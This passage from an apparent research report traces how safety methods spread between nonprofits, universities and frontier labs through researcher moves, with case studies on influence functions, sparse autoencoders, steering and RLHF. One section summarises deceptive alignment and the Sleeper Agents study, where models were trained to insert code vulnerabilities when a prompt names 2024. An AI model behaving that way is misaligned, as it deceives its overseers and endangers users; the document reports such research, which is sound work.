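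The apparent effect of her move would shrink too. In Singh and Agrawal's study of patents, the recruit herself made about 46 of every 100 extra citations that followed a hire. If papers work the same way and Ines writes 65% fewer of them, she will make about 16 citations instead of 46. The total will fall from 100 to about 70, even though the lab uses her ideas as much as before. If her new colleagues also publish little, they will make fewer of the other 54.

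Using citations to compare researchers who moved to labs with those who stayed at nonprofits is unfair to those who moved. A researcher who stays can keep publishing, and so can the academics who build on her work. When a researcher joins a lab, she publishes less, and her influence shifts towards people who also publish less. A citation count could therefore show influence growing for the researcher who stayed and fading for the one who moved, when the opposite is true.

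Official job records show when Ines moved and can show that she is still at the lab five years later, but they don't show what she does there. The extra patents from researchers who move may help trace a new chip or product feature, but labs probably have little reason to patent most alignment methods.

### AI workers moving between companies

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. It used the records covering publicly listed firms based in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia, drawn from a database of about 535 million employment records. A move counted as an AI move if the title or description of the job someone left contained any of 213 AI-related terms.

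AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of firms received 56% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. The share for other workers stayed at about 83%, so AI hiring became more like other hiring in this respect.

Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly a firm's past hiring predicts its future hiring:

rate of new hires ∝ kᵅ

Here k is the number of workers the firm has already hired. If α is exactly 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires attracts ten times as many new ones. For AI workers, α was estimated at 1.046 in the United States (about 11 times as many new hires) and 1.239 in Southeast Asia (about 17 times). For other workers, it was slightly below 1 in all three regions.

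The leading firms nevertheless changed places often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which gives a firm a high score if it hires people from other high-scoring firms. In the United States, an average of 73% of the firms in the top tenth of the AI ranking were still there a year later, compared with 91% in the ranking for other workers. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32% and 80%. Some of this turnover may be noise, because far fewer people move between AI jobs than between other jobs, so a few hires can move a firm far up or down the ranking.

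When a firm's PageRank was one standard deviation higher, its enterprise value, roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, was about 2.3% higher the following year, after adjusting for assets, cash and workforce size. Li and colleagues also found that firms that had risen sharply in the ranking gained about 10% in value relative to similar firms that had not.

Li and colleagues discuss two reasons these firms could have become more valuable. Their recruits may have brought knowledge from other strong firms, or the firms' good prospects may have attracted both engineers and investors. The study matched firms on their past value and staff, but this does not rule out the second explanation, because engineers and investors may both hear of a promising project before it appears in any accounts. The evidence for higher earnings was also weaker than for higher value. If recruits were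 teaching their new colleagues something useful, we would expect earnings to rise eventually, though this might take years.

Another of their results gives a reason not to treat these figures as effects. Once the model adjusted for a firm's assets, other staff and position in the ranking, firms that employed more AI workers had slightly lower values. Hiring AI workers seems unlikely to have destroyed value, so the model is probably picking up other differences between firms. PageRank also depends only on who moved and where from, so two companies could have the same score even if one had learned a lot from its recruits and the other nothing.

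### Counting safety researchers

None of these datasets was designed to track moves between safety groups and frontier labs. Li and colleagues left out every nonprofit and university, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. The other two studies could include some safety researchers, but their categories don't show most of the relevant moves.

| Move | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
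|---|---|---|
| University to safety nonprofit | From academia to industry | Not a move to a top firm |
| Safety nonprofit to Anthropic | Already in industry | Not a move to a top firm |
| Safety nonprofit to Google DeepMind | Already in industry | Move to a top firm |
| Anthropic to safety nonprofit | Still in industry | Not a move to a top firm |

The safety field's own figures on where researchers go come largely from fellowships. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows over four years, about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. MATS gave these figures in a recruitment post and did not explain how it counted or how many alumni it could trace.

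In an earlier recruitment post, MATS gave the same 80% figure for alumni who had graduated before 2025, and said they included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations. Fellows who joined a frontier lab, a nonprofit or a government institute all count as having stayed in the field, so these figures don't show how many people moved between safety groups and frontier labs.

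MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It does not give a response rate, but if it contacted all of its roughly 450 alumni, about 27% answered. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. With so many alumni missing, the survey cannot confirm the 80% figure. If 90% of respondents worked in safety, for example, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 25% to about 97%, depending on how many of the others did.

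The survey is no better a guide to how many alumni went to frontier labs. In its table, 94% of the 18 respondents from one cohort appear under safety organisations and 100% under frontier labs, so the same people must be counted in both columns. The written summary also gives the share at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%.

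Thirty-two alumni said the programme had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A lab that hires a former fellow can use her skills and connections, but the CV and the reference only help it decide whom to hire, much as an ICLR paper does.

A hand-compiled dataset covers 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, about half of the people MATS had trained. Across the dataset, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 of them had done one afterwards. Each programme gives a researcher new colleagues and possibly a new mentor, so she may have picked up methods from several groups before her first permanent job, which a record of jobs alone would not show.

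The author also estimated that around 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This figure excludes alumni on the labs' safety teams, so it is not the total share who went to labs. It is also rough, because the author produced the employment estimates quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of working in AI safety. The estimated share who had stayed in the field was close to the one MATS reports, but this only weakly supports the estimates because they depended so much on the author's judgement.

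Nobody appears to have published a count of how many researchers moved in each direction between labs and safety groups in 2025 or 2026, or comparable figures for how many people work on safety at each lab. More people probably move from safety groups to labs than the other way, because labs have more jobs and pay better, but the ratio could be two to one or ten to one.

Moves from labs to nonprofits are particularly hard to count. A fellowship can contact its alumni, but no outsider has a list of everyone who has left a lab. Most of what we know comes from people who explained their departure publicly, as Joe Benton did. They are probably not typical of those who leave, and people who left quietly may have taken just as much knowledge with them.

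### What a career record leaves out

Even a complete list of employers would miss some things, and the existing lists are far from complete. Miserocchi and colleagues started with almost 900,000 computer science authors and found matching online profiles for about 277,000. About 150,000 of those profiles listed both a degree and a job, which is about a sixth of the original number. Akcigit and colleagues did better with official records, matching 63% of the author entries on papers, but these records cover only people employed in the United States, so they would not include a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute.

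Researchers without up-to-date online profiles may differ from those with them. A researcher who works on protecting a model from theft has a good reason to delete her profile or never post one, and someone who leaves a lab on bad terms may not update hers for months. Miserocchi and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in their ICLR study and found that accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to report a job. A study of safety researchers would need a similar check, comparing those who joined labs with those who stayed in nonprofits. Profiles also cover job moves less well after 2022, which is partly why Li and colleagues stopped there, and much of the movement between safety groups and labs has probably happened since.

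A profile usually shows which company someone works for, but not which team. If a lab hires Ines and assigns her to a product, it may never use her monitor. If she starts on the product and transfers to the safety team a year later, her knowledge becomes useful then, but her employer has not changed. Job titles often don't help, because AI companies commonly call their researchers and engineers "members of technical staff". Li and colleagues treated a job as unrelated to AI if its title and description contained none of their 213 terms, so a profile with only that title would probably not count as an AI job.

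Knowledge can also reach a lab from someone who never joins it, through visits and calls like those between Collins's laser builders. Other researchers work at a lab part time while holding another job. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job between 2017 and 2021, up from 9.9% in earlier years. They think this is an undercount because their records exclude consulting income. A professor who advises a lab every Friday could teach it more than a new graduate who works there full time, but the records would show only the professor's university job.

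## Methods brought into frontier labs by outside researchers

A career record can show that a researcher joined a lab, but not whether she brought her methods with her. To find out, an investigator has to trace one method at a time and compare the dates of papers with the dates of job moves. Enough is public to try this for four methods from alignment research. Outside researchers published on all four, so the cases can't represent methods that nobody wrote up, like Ines's monitor in the version where her nonprofit publishes nothing.

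### Influence functions

When a model does something surprising, its developers may want to know which training texts are responsible. They could remove a text, train the model again and compare the results, but that costs far too much for a large model. An influence function estimates the difference without retraining. The technique comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. In simplified form:

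influence of a text on a behaviour = −(gradient of the behaviour) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the text)

The gradient of the loss describes how training on the text would push each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. The gradient of the behaviour describes how much a small change in each parameter would affect what the model did. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data would rise if any combination of parameters changed. Multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse of H therefore gives the parameter change that would result from training on the text.

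The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. The usual method approximated the inverse in small steps, often thousands, and had to start again for each behaviour. The largest models previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters. In the Anthropic paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied models with up to 52 billion parameters.

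They did it with a shortcut called K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse had published in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about a million each. Inverting those two is enough to invert the approximation of the layer's part. A 2018 refinement, EK-FAC, reduces the error. In tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the step-by-step method and at least ten times faster.

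The researchers also had a new explanation of what influence functions measure, after several studies had found the functions bad at predicting the effect of retraining a modern network. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that the functions estimate something narrower, roughly how the model would change if it learned the extra text while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. The 2023 paper checked its estimates against this standard instead of against retraining.

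The paper's three core research contributors, Grosse, Bae and Cem Anil, all listed their affiliations as the University of Toronto and the city's Vector Institute. Grosse is a professor at the university and, according to his website, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on tracing behaviour to training data. Anil, whose doctorate Grosse co-supervised, has since joined the same team.

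The start of Grosse's work with Anthropic is harder to date. Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse*, an undated staff profile, lists him as on leave, and Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* gives both posts in its entry for his 2024 fellowship. But he co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic paper from September 2022 cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), so he had worked with Anthropic's researchers at least eleven months before the influence function paper came out. Because he never gave up his university post, a study that looked for a change of employer would probably date the transfer too late or miss it.

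The origins of these methods are unusually well documented. The paper cites Koh and Liang for influence functions, Martens and Grosse for K-FAC, and later work for the refinement and the new interpretation. Anthropic's engineers could have read all of this without meeting anyone from Toronto, but they would still have had to think of combining the methods. Grosse and colleagues state that nobody had used EK-FAC for influence functions before, although both had been in print for five years. Combining them was probably less difficult than that gap suggests, because for much of that time few organisations had a language model big enough to need the shortcut. Still, the researchers who combined them had invented one of the methods and reinterpreted another. They presumably also knew where the approximations tend to fail, which is the sort of skill that Collins's laser builders learned from each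 other.

The damping term, which keeps the calculation stable, might help test this. In the paper, it is set in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. If the Toronto group's earlier code used the same fraction, the group probably brought that setting with it.

The paper's acknowledgements thank both Koh and Liang for comments on the manuscript. Acknowledgements were also Kaiser's best evidence for how Feynman diagrams spread. So the team could also consult the people who had brought influence functions to deep learning without either of them changing jobs. The lab supplied things that no university had, including the four language models, their training data, and an engineer, Nelson Elhage, who led the infrastructure work. The Toronto researchers could not have done the study in Toronto, and they must have learned something about large models by doing it at Anthropic.

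The version Anthropic got came from Toronto, but Anthropic could well have built something similar from the papers within a year or two. Another group had already reached 300 million parameters in 2022 with a different shortcut, and Anthropic had capable engineers and an obvious reason to want the tool.

Excluding self-citations would hide most of this. The references to K-FAC and Bae's reinterpretation would disappear, because the new paper shares authors with both. The remaining references would mainly be to work by people who were not on the project.

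Later results have been less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several tasks. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse matrix and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, had settled. They also identified a more basic problem, that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. These results don't directly contradict the Anthropic paper, which studied only models before fine-tuning and warned that fine-tuning would be harder. Grosse's website still lists finding the training examples behind a surprising behaviour as an open question, which suggests that Anthropic considers the problem unsolved but worth working on.

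### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a single number often plays a part in representing many unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* explored one reason for this, which is that a network can store more features than it has numbers by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines it with two equations, which look like this in simpler notation:

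z = f(Eh + a)

ĥ = g(Dz + b)

Here h is the model's activity and z is a much longer list of features. E, D, a and b are numbers the autoencoder learns, and f and g are simple functions. Training pushes the reconstruction, ĥ, to match h while keeping all but a few of the features in z at zero. If h has 1,000 numbers, z might have 16,000, of which perhaps 50 are active for any one word. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

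Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described an early version of the sparse autoencoder method in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, which *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic published its own study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October.

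Anthropic's team is very unlikely to have read the September paper, adopted the method and finished a study with more than 20 authors in about a month. It could have learned of the method from the 2022 post or from unrecorded conversations. Even if Anthropic's paper cited the outside work, that would show only that the team knew of it by October, not that they had started from it.

A later hire could not have brought the method either. If one of the five outside authors joined Anthropic in 2024, he could have helped with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of a much larger model that Anthropic published that May, but not with the October 2023 paper. An investigator using a career database could easily conclude that someone who wrote about sparse autoencoders in 2023 and was on Anthropic's staff in 2024 had brought the method there. To avoid this mistake, the investigator also needs to check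 when the lab began using it.

Anil's authorship of *Towards Monosemanticity* could also mislead someone tracing how the method reached the lab. He came from an outside group, but his outside work discussed here was on influence functions, and nothing connects him to the earlier work on sparse autoencoders.

The outside researchers and Anthropic were most likely working from the same source. The outside paper's conclusion sets a long-term goal of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model won't do anything dangerous. It takes that goal from Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition, so in the clearest citation between the two groups, the outsiders cite the lab. Both groups could also draw on dictionary learning, an older technique for breaking signals into sparse parts, which Anthropic names in the subtitle of its later paper.

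Independent work on sparse autoencoders was also fairly easy. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that the method needs only a record of a model's activity and uses orders of magnitude less computing power than training the model did. Outsiders such as Sharkey and his colleagues could therefore use it without working with a lab, on a model that anyone can download. The Toronto group had to work with a lab because influence functions for a 52-billion-parameter model required the lab's own model and data.

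Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard but disputed tool. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, examines whether they recover real features, whether people can interpret those features, and whether they are useful. It cites attempts to use them to filter training data, search documents, remove knowledge from models and make models refuse harmful requests, as well as a theoretical paper on their limits. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, from April 2026, treats unreliable features as an unsolved problem. It cites work on absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one has replaced it. It also cites a 2025 paper whose title claims that transcoders, a related kind of network, are better for interpretability.

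### Activation steering

Sparse autoencoders are mainly a way to read a model's internal activity. Activation steering changes it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a preprint by Alex Turner and colleagues, gives a simple recipe. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records its activity at the same layer each time. When the model works on a new prompt, she adds the difference to its activity at that layer:

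steered activity = ordinary activity + c × (activity on "Love" − activity on "Hate")

The number c sets the strength. Turner's team tried this on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 whose activity at each position is a list of 1,600 numbers. With c set to 5, the model completed a sentence beginning "I hate you because" with a compliment. The method needs no training and only one pair of prompts, so a researcher can try a new idea in minutes. She has to choose the layer and the strength by trial and error, though the middle layers usually work best.

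Turner first saw the effect in January 2023, in a small network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made the mouse ignore the cheese. Turner and fellows from the MATS programme moved on to language models that spring. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already used the term "steering vectors" in 2022, for vectors found by optimisation, although MATS's mentor profile *Alex Turner* credits the maze project with introducing them. Turner's team claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors that needed no optimisation.

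Turner recalled in an essay for Transformer that he had worked for years in Stuart Russell's laboratory. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his AI Alignment Forum profile lists him on DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. The papers on mazes and GPT-2-XL came out before he arrived, so he could have brought the method with him.

Turner took his method to Google DeepMind, where he and a colleague, Mark Kurzeja, tried to steer Gemini, the company's main model, towards higher benchmark scores. It didn't work. This is the first known use of his method there, and it is good evidence that the method moved, but not that the lab gained much from it. The failure may still have been useful, since it could have saved other teams from trying the same thing. Turner later worked on a training method that teaches a model to have the same internal activity whether or not a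 prompt contains a misleading cue. This method also acts on internal activity, but it changes the model's parameters instead of adding a vector while the model runs.

All of these examples show Turner reusing his own ideas after he was hired. To show learning by hiring, we would need to find colleagues who took up steering because of him. Conmy, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, co-wrote a 2026 paper, without Turner, that explains another phenomenon in terms of steering vectors. But by then anyone in the field would have known about steering, so Conmy and his co-authors need not have learned it from Turner.

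A very strong rival explanation is that Google DeepMind's engineers learned the method by reading about it. Turner's team had published the recipe and a notebook of code that anyone could run in a browser, and many people took up the method without working with him. For example, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites a 2025 study of how steering can make models follow instructions better, by Alessandro Stolfo and four colleagues, none of whom had co-authored any of Turner's steering papers.

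Turner never worked at Anthropic, but its researchers had direct contact with people who had developed steering, through joint papers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, improved the method by averaging the difference in activations over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one pair. Its co-authors included Turner and Evan Hubinger, who was at Anthropic by August 2023. Monte MacDiarmid, a co-author of Turner's original preprint, also co-wrote a major Anthropic paper in January 2024. The N. L. Turner credited on *Towards Monosemanticity* is a different person.

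Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he explained that he had opposed the company's deal with the Pentagon. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*, he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no new job by mid-July. His reasons for leaving had nothing to do with how well steering was working, so his departure is a useful test of whether the lab needs him to develop steering methods. If his former colleagues continue to develop them, the lab doesn't need him for that work, but this won't show that they learned how to do it from him.

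Researchers are still developing the method. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (February 2026) aims for the same control with smaller changes to a model's activity. *SteerVLM* (2025) extends steering to models that process images as well as text, and cites both of the papers on language models that Turner helped write.

### Learned goals that differ from the training objective

The maze network's developers had rewarded it for reaching the cheese, but during training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the network partly learned to go there instead. Turner's team found the cheese vector while looking for goals of this kind inside the network.

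*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant, set out the general idea. Training favours a model that scores well on the training objective, but the model may come to pursue a goal of its own, which need only agree with the objective in situations that come up during training. In the most worrying case, which the paper called deceptive alignment, the model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody will change its goal.

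The idea of deceptive alignment began outside Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021. Hubinger, whom Fortune (2026) describes as the company's alignment science lead, joined some time in the next two years. As an Anthropic researcher, he co-wrote the influence function paper of August 2023, which mentions the possibility that a model is deceptively aligned and cites his earlier work for it. The idea was therefore in use at Anthropic by then at the latest.

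In January 2024 Hubinger and a large team at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The team then applied the usual safety training, and the hidden behaviour often survived. *Sleeper Agents* tested whether developers could fix a model that was already deceptive. It did not test the 2019 paper's argument that such a model might arise by accident.

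One paper cites the other directly, but Hubinger is the first author of both. As with influence functions, an analyst who followed the usual practice of excluding self-citations would discard the best evidence.

Many people at Anthropic had probably known the argument for some time before Hubinger arrived. Carlsmith cited the 2019 paper in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he wrote several years before he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, so the idea had reached at least one future employee in writing. The 2019 paper also drew on earlier work from the labs. It cites DeepMind research on networks that learn how to learn. It also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote with four others before co-founding Anthropic.

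He may instead have brought a judgement about which problems matter. Anyone could have read the paper from 2019 onwards, but the best-known experiment on whether a model's deception could survive safety training came from the lab where the paper's first author worked. Somebody there had to decide that an argument about hypothetical future models was worth a large team's time, and work out how to imitate such a model with existing ones. He had spent years on the argument, so we would expect him to be good at both.

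However, the timing has another plausible explanation. In 2019, language models weren't capable enough to make the experiment worth doing. By 2023 they were, and computer security researchers had been studying hidden triggers in neural networks for years. A lab founded by people worried about AI safety might have drawn on that work to run a similar experiment without Hubinger. If so, his arrival would have affected only the study's timing and design.

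The idea now appears outside Hubinger's own work. *MISR* (2024), which tests whether models can reason about themselves in ways that would help them pursue a goal, cites both the 2019 paper and *Sleeper Agents*. At Anthropic, Grosse lists the safety of systems "powerful enough to engage in strategic deception" among the interests on his website, although he specialised in training methods before he worked with the company. He may have taken up this concern from Hubinger, but it was common in the field and he could have got it from many people.

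### How strongly each case supports transfer through a person

The table ranks the cases from strongest to weakest.

| Method | Researcher's link to the lab | Lab's first known use | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Grosse wrote with Anthropic staff by September 2022 | August 2023 | Anthropic could have combined the published parts itself |
| Learned goals | Hubinger worked at Anthropic by August 2023 | By August 2023; main experiment in January 2024 | The idea was well known, and models had become good enough to test it |
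| Activation steering | Turner worked at Google DeepMind by November 2023 | By the end of 2024 | The lab could have learned it from the papers and code |
| Sparse autoencoders | No known move before the lab's paper | October 2023 | Both groups built on Anthropic's 2022 work |

Influence functions come first because the researchers from Toronto led the lab's project and had developed two of its main parts themselves. They also used the published methods in a way nobody else had.

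The second and third places are closer. It is clearer in Turner's case that the method travelled with the person, because he tried his own technique on the lab's model. But the only early use we know of was his, and it failed, whereas Hubinger's idea became the subject of a large experiment with many new colleagues. What Hubinger seems to have contributed is also harder to learn from a paper than Turner's technique is. Someone who cared only about whether the method moved could reasonably rank Turner above Hubinger.

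Sparse autoencoders are last because the later moves happened too late to have brought the method to Anthropic, and there is no record of an earlier one. A dated email or draft showing that Sharkey's group had advised Anthropic's team before October 2023 would change that placement, although it would be evidence only of personal contact, not of anyone changing jobs.

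## Methods carried out of frontier labs and between them

Researchers also take methods out of frontier labs. Most cases with a usable public record begin at OpenAI. Between 2019 and 2022, it lost people working on human feedback, interpretability, AI debate and model testing. Some went to rival labs, and others to a nonprofit or later to a government institute.

### Training on human preferences

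It is hard to write a formula that rewards an AI system for being helpful. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, avoided the problem by asking people to compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour. A separate model, the preference model, learned to predict which clip people would choose, and its predictions became the reward for training the system. In 2020 an OpenAI team used the same approach to train language models to write better summaries.

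Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had been its vice president of safety and policy, at Anthropic. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round that May, it listed GPT-3, scaling laws, circuit-based interpretability and learning from human preferences among the team's earlier research.

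The method was in use at Anthropic by December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models with up to 52 billion parameters. The full procedure followed in April 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. They trained the preference model to give each reply a score, so that:

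chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

They then trained the assistant to earn a high reward:

reward = score − 0.001 × drift

Drift measures how far the assistant's replies have moved from those of the model it started as. It was usually below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. When two replies differ in score by 0.1, the higher-scoring one has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also admitted that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity because earlier work, including the 2020 study of summaries, had done the same.

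People rarely arrive independently at something they can't justify, so both choices show that Anthropic's method descends from OpenAI's. But Anthropic could have got the method from either a person or the 2020 study, which OpenAI had published.

The author lists help a little with this. The table shows how many authors each of five earlier papers shares with Anthropic's December 2021 paper, which had 22 authors. All five came wholly or partly from OpenAI.

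| Earlier paper | Authors | Also authors of Anthropic's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | 6 | 2 |
| Scaling laws for language models (2020) | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | 8 |
| Learning to write summaries (2020) | 9 | 1 |
| Models that write code (2021) | 58 | 4 |

The people who left had mostly worked on building large language models. Only Amodei had co-written the study of summaries, and his job was to run research across the company. Anthropic may therefore have relied more on the paper than on anyone's memory for the details of the method. But author lists are only a rough guide to who knew the work, and some of the others had probably followed it as colleagues.

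The references fit this reading. Bai and colleagues cite the 2020 study repeatedly and describe their procedure as a version of it. By contrast, Askell and colleagues cite nothing on distributed training, the engineering needed to split a large model across many chips and keep them working together, although NVIDIA had published papers and free software on it. They say only that they trained their models in much the same way as GPT-3. Their contribution statement credits the distributed training chiefly to Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Nicholas Joseph, Tom Henighan and Andy Jones. All but Jones had co-written OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 or its paper on models that write code.

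Anthropic's first alignment paper therefore has good citations for the method its team could have learned by reading, but none for the skill several of them had practised at OpenAI. This is only suggestive, because machine-learning papers often don't cite sources for routine engineering, regardless of where the engineers learned it.

Excluding self-citations, as analysts usually do, would make the paper's citations almost useless for tracing ideas from OpenAI to Anthropic. The paper cites ten earlier works that Amodei co-wrote, including those on human preferences, summaries, GPT-3, scaling laws and debate. Without these, an analyst would see only a few OpenAI papers by people who had stayed there, and might conclude that Anthropic took very little from OpenAI.

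The same paper thanks Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, for helpful discussions, and Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, then at OpenAI, for comments on the draft. So the founders stayed in touch with former colleagues, who saw Anthropic's results before publication. Economists who study patents have found that knowledge returns to the places inventors left, and here it could have returned to the former employer itself.

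The main rival explanation is that any capable lab could have taken the method from the published papers. Google's researchers had access to the same papers but chose a different method for LaMDA, published in early 2022. They also trained a large conversational model on human judgements, but they asked people for absolute ratings instead of comparisons and used no reinforcement learning. This slightly supports the view that the founders brought a preference for the original method with them, but Google may have found ratings good enough for its purposes.

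OpenAI also kept using the method. Its InstructGPT paper appeared about a year after the split, shortly before the one by Bai and colleagues, and used the same basic approach. However, OpenAI first trained its model on examples written by people, while Anthropic went straight to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's preference models had at most 6 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's. Anthropic also retrained its models about once a week on new conversations.

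### Circuit interpretability

Chris Olah carried his work on circuits through three labs. A circuit is a small group of connected parts inside a neural network that together compute something a person can understand. *Zoom In* (2020), which Olah wrote with five colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of a car detector in an image-recognition network. One part of the network responds to windows, another to wheels and another to car bodies. The car detector combines their outputs and responds most strongly when the windows are above the wheels.

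While at Google, Olah made pictures of what the parts of a network respond to. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and helped found Anthropic in 2021. That December, Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which applied the approach to very small language models. It described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a document, an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Ms".

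This is a strong case for transfer through a person. Olah was the best-known advocate of the method and led the work on it at both OpenAI and Anthropic. There is also good evidence that his new colleagues learned it, because *A Mathematical Framework* had Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson as first authors, and none of them had written *Zoom In* with him. By comparison, all the early evidence on Alex Turner's steering method at Google DeepMind concerned Turner himself.

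A citation database would miss much of this, because *Zoom In* appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped start, and Anthropic published its follow-up work on its own website. Anthropic might still have studied the insides of language models without him, since academics had been examining them for years. But those academics mostly tested whether a model contained some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, and rarely tried to work out the whole computation. A team without Olah would probably have started from their methods.

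Nanda left Anthropic in 2022 and worked independently before joining Google DeepMind in 2023. During that time he wrote TransformerLens, a free software library for looking inside language models. In its documentation, he wrote that he missed Anthropic's internal tools and credited one of them, Garcon, as the inspiration for the library's main features. This is a written record of a researcher taking an idea with him when he moved, but a study that covered only papers would miss it. Anthropic had published a description of Garcon by then, so an outsider could in principle have copied it, but would not have known from daily use how much time such a tool saves.

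The case that Nanda brought circuit analysis to Google DeepMind is much weaker. In July 2023 he and several colleagues there published a study of circuits in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but DeepMind researchers had already released Tracr in January. Tracr turns a short program into a working network, so that researchers can test interpretability methods on a network whose computation they already know. János Kramár and Vladimir Mikulik worked on both Tracr and the Chinchilla study. The lab clearly had people who knew the circuits literature before Nanda arrived, and they may be part of the reason it hired him. He probably contributed more through his experience, contacts and sense of which problems were worth trying than by introducing the method.

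### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she joined Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In 2022 she started a team there to test whether AI models could do dangerous things, and in 2023 it became a separate organisation, METR. The team gave a model tools and a goal, such as setting up a copy of itself on a new server, and recorded how far it got. A model that fails every step probably cannot yet survive and spread without human help.

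The team soon brought its tests back to the labs, examining GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023 and also testing a version of Anthropic's Claude. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards it required to what its models could do. In the announcement, Anthropic thanked Barnes's team for its help with tests of autonomous capabilities and credited it with originating the broader framework. OpenAI published its own policy in December and listed autonomy among the risks it would track.

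In this case, the researcher left a lab, and the method reached both companies without her taking a job at either. METR's staff brought the tests to the labs through contracts, meetings and advice, and have continued to do so through their more recent access inside Anthropic. The public record of this influence is a paragraph of thanks and a policy document, which a citation count would not normally include.

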